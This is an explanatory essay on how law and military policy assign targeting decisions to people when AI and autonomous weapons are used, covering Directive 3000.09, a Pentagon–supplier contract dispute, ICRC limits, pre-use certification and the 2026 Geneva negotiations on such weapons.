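When deaths rise from 50 to 3,000, the share due to the software depends on which change is counted first. If the software is counted first, it added 450 deaths and the loose rules added 2,500. If the rules are counted first, they added 250 and the software added 2,700. Both calculations are correct because most of the deaths required both changes. In a real war, an outsider sees only the death tolls before and after both changes, and has to guess what the toll would have been with each change alone.

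Each change may also encourage the other. A commander with 37,000 names and a few weeks has a reason to shorten the checks, and one who has decided to strike on weaker evidence has more use for software that supplies names. A ban on the software would save fewer lives than the table suggests if commanders kept the loose rules and chose targets some other way, perhaps by bombing whole districts.

Armed forces could learn much from records they already have. They could check samples of approved and rejected recommendations, and they could replay old decisions. For example, Central Command could give the data it held on 27 February to several teams, some with Maven and some without, and vary the teams' time limits and rules. Because Minab is now well known, the test would need other sites whose use had changed but whose database entries had not. The share of those sites that each team put on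 its target list would fill in the missing parts of the table, at least for errors of this kind.

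## How military policy and law assign decisions to people

The law of war obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it doesn't specify how long the check must take or who must make it. An officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on a name could therefore count as the human who approved the attack. Governments and lawyers have proposed more specific rules. Some, based on the judgement view, require a person to take part at the time of the attack. Others, based on the weak-link view, have people choose targets and test weapons beforehand, because supporters of that view expect people to decide poorly under fire.

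### The American directive

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This wording can be interpreted broadly. A weapon must allow people to exercise judgement, but nobody has to exercise it before each shot. The commander who orders the launch can exercise it without ever seeing a target. The Pentagon also hasn't defined "appropriate", which Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised. American diplomats argued in a 2018 paper that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon. That is true, but without a fixed level, a breach of the rule is very hard to prove.

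The directive sets stricter requirements for the machine. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. Its controls must show its status and make clear which actions are the operator's. A lack of such information contributed to the accidents on the *John S. McCain* and the *Gettysburg*.

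Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. If its software, targets or surroundings later change substantially, or the enemy is likely to use very different countermeasures, it needs both approvals again.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. But objects such as aircraft may have people inside. Patriot, which does a similar job, killed three friendly airmen in 2003 while its crews were supervising it. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests, but the exemption is defensible only if those tests include many friendly aircraft.

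The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. Read literally, this excludes software like Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't attack them. The directive's rule on human judgement therefore probably didn't cover the software that helped put the school in Minab on a list of targets. The directive doesn't bind the CIA either, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic noted in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

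On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which it must then review every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and respects the chain of command. It doesn't repeat the phrase about human judgement. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which fits a person on the loop better than one in the loop. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Until it does, the 2023 wording is the best public guide to American policy.

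### A supplier's limits

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose language model the military used in Maven, disputed who could restrict the military's use of the company's technology. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using the technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using the model, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

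Anthropic was asking for more than the directive requires, because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. A contract also appeals to anyone who doubts that the policy will last, because a secretary of defense can rewrite the directive at any time but can't change a contract without the company's agreement. The Pentagon can answer that voters can't remove a company's managers, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to decide during a war which weapons work.

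Trump's June memorandum largely supports the Pentagon's position. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as covering any AI company that wants to limit how the government uses its products. The memorandum is a little narrower, since it refers to a repeated pattern of conduct and allows waivers of up to a year.

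In October Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). A ruling probably won't settle how much human judgement a weapon needs.

### Control during the attack

Campaigners and many governments prefer the disputed standard of "meaningful human control". On the strictest reading, a person must approve each target shortly before the attack. Heyns's demand that a person make a new decision each time leads to this reading.

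A looser version lets the weapon choose individual targets if people have restricted its use tightly enough to foresee what it will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, set out such limits in 2021. They restrict the type of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and they rule out using these weapons where civilians are present. People must also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Under these limits, a commander could send a weapon to attack tanks for half an hour in a valley with no civilians.

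A simple formula shows how much the limits on area and time can achieve. If a weapon examines *d* harmless people per square kilometre per hour, searches an area *A* for a time *T*, and wrongly attacks a share *f* of the harmless people it examines, then

expected wrongful attacks = *d* × *A* × *T* × *f*.

If *d* is 500 and *f* is one in a thousand, searching four square kilometres for an hour leads to two wrongful attacks on average. Restricting the search to a quarter of a square kilometre for ten minutes reduces the average to about 0.02. But if fighters are spread evenly through the town, the weapon also finds 96 times fewer of them, so the proportion of its attacks that are wrongful doesn't change. Limits on area and time improve that proportion only if the commander knows where the fighters are and the civilians aren't. Limiting the type of target, for example to tanks, can improve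 it more, because few civilians own anything that looks like one.

Like this looser version, the directive requires a weapon to stay within limits of time and area. But the commander sets those limits, and nothing in the rule prevents him from choosing a whole province for a week.

### Certification before it

Heller would put the main human decision before the battle, in what he calls "meaningful human certification". Robotics professor Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, had made the case for it in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She objected that human control could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching it until impact with the power to abort, and she thought people were likely to fail at either task.

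One of her examples is a 1994 accident over northern Iraq. Two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One person on the radar aircraft overhead had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the colleague talking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors. The pilots were in full control of their weapons, so a rule requiring human approval of the attack would not have prevented the shootdown.

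Cummings wants certification at two levels. Senior people, with time to decide and lawyers to advise them, would certify that a target is legitimate and say under what conditions a force may attack it. Engineers and the military would then certify that the weapon can find and hit that target more reliably than a person would. For moving targets, she wants proof that the weapon is significantly better than people. This is a stricter test than Heller's, which requires the weapon only to do as well as soldiers. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

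In 2019 she thought that cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk already met her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, and that no weapon using machine learning to recognise moving targets came close to meeting it. At the time, recognition software could mislabel a school bus lying on its side. The software has improved since, but a good average score still wouldn't establish how a weapon performs on objects it rarely encounters.

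Two Tomahawks hit the school in Minab seven years later. The mistake was made at the first level, where people had certified the school as a military target, so better missiles would not have helped. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen, citing the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999, but says that the line of accountability in these cases is quite clear. More than six months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions, so that line was not clear to the public.

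The second level requires a great deal of testing. If testers see no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below *p* only if

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*.

Testers would need about 3,000 encounters with harmless people, with no wrongful attack, to certify that the weapon's error rate is below one in a thousand. A single mistake would raise the number to about 4,700. The trials must also resemble the battlefield, and a substantial change to the software may mean starting again. To show that the weapon beats soldiers, testers would also have to put soldiers through the same trials. All this is expensive, though simulation can provide some of the encounters. An army that can't afford the trials has no basis to claim that its weapon is more careful than a soldier.

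Certification also requires somebody to notice when its conditions no longer hold. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, for a report published in October 2026. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor them continuously once they were in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered a small part of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so the problem may be smaller than these figures suggest. But people who certify weapons can be overworked too, and their mistakes are repeated in every copy of a weapon.

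### A ship and a town

The table applies these standards to a ship defending itself against missiles and to an armed drone searching a town for fighters.

| Standard | Ship's missile defence | Drone searching a town | Who has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Too slow against a massed attack | Allowed while the video link works | The operator, at the moment of attack |
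| Limits on area, time and target type | Allowed if the crew can stop it | Not allowed among civilians | The commander, who must know what is in the area |
| Certification before use | Allowed if tests show it is better than a crew | Allowed only if tests show it is better than soldiers in similar towns | The testers, and whoever must notice that conditions have changed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after two senior reviews | The officials who approve it and the commander who uses it |

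In the first section's example of ten missiles arriving together, the supervisor had two seconds for each. Cummings puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention, which leaves a second and a half for thought. A supervisor who had to approve each shot would therefore either respond too late to save the ship or start pressing the button out of habit. The captain's judgement is better used to decide when to switch the system on and in which direction it may fire.

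Certification wouldn't have been enough on the *Gettysburg*, because its system for identifying friendly aircraft was out of order that night. No test done months earlier could have revealed that. But a certificate could require the weapon to check its own identification system and to stop firing automatically when the check fails.

The same ship may also need different rules on different days. The captain of the *Vincennes* faced one aircraft near a civilian airfield and had more than three minutes, enough for someone to check whether it was climbing. A rule that required approval to fire in that situation, and allowed automatic fire only against fast objects close to the sea, would do little to weaken the ship's defences.

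In the town, requiring an operator to approve each target lets him use what he sees, such as a man dropping his rifle. But the experiments on people checking machine advice suggest that he will miss many errors if he is hurried. The enemy can also jam the link between the operator and the drone. The drone must then either abandon the attack, which makes jamming a complete defence, or continue without approval.

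Heller now doubts that machines will outperform soldiers in dense cities in the coming decades, if ever. So for now, his test and the ICRC's limits both rule out using the drone in the town. If the drone passed his test, Heller would allow its use and perhaps require it, while the ICRC would still forbid a weapon that targets people, however accurate it was.

### What states agreed in September

Governments have been arguing about these standards for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

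A group of government experts met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). IANS reports that the text treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, and restricts systems that can't operate within the rules of armed conflict.

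Earlier drafts went further and included a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, reported that this was among the provisions American and Russian diplomats removed when they spent nearly 15 hours cutting the text on the last day. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays the same article, describes the provision as covering only "certain" targets. If so, it was never a general duty to approve each one. The provision might also have changed little in practice, since a review lasting a few seconds would presumably have satisfied it.

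The two delegations removed a check by people during the attack, and their other changes weakened the case for relying on certification instead. They cut a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. Human Rights Watch, as quoted by IANS, found that the final text also dropped references to design and development and to explaining or tracing how a system had reached a decision. Certification takes place during design and development, and it does little good if weapons don't have to be predictable.

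The American position is odd, because the Pentagon's own directive requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain, and lists "traceable" and "reliable" among its AI principles. The United States may not want an international text to set rules that it can now change by itself. The State Department didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

### The November conference

The convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer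 robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states narrowed a proposal for rules on these weapons. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft only proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the states had dropped both terms and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

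The expert group now has two years to write that instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the outcome a non-committal process in which the United States and Russia each hold a veto. Both descriptions are accurate, because the group may recommend a binding protocol but any of the 128 states can then refuse it.

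Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline. According to RBC-Ukraine, however, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States was still in no hurry, and a lawyer from Human Rights Watch rejected its proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate.

Russia had rejected "meaningful human control" in its earlier papers. If each state may choose its own methods, a new treaty would add little.

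China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control, according to Outlook India, and in November China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. A 2022 Chinese working paper suggests that China would give up little by doing so. The paper's criteria for unacceptable autonomous weapons include having no human involvement at any stage and being impossible to stop once launched. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and a ban on such weapons would not cover most of the drones in this dispute.

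The ICRC wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restrict the rest. After the conference, it regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had supported a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. About 100 states support binding rules. More may have supported the resolution because an "instrument" can also be a set of recommendations. RBC-Ukraine reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

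The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the consensus rule, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The lawyer from Human Rights Watch said treaties can take as little as 15 months. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither the United States nor Russia joined the 1997 or 2008 treaty.
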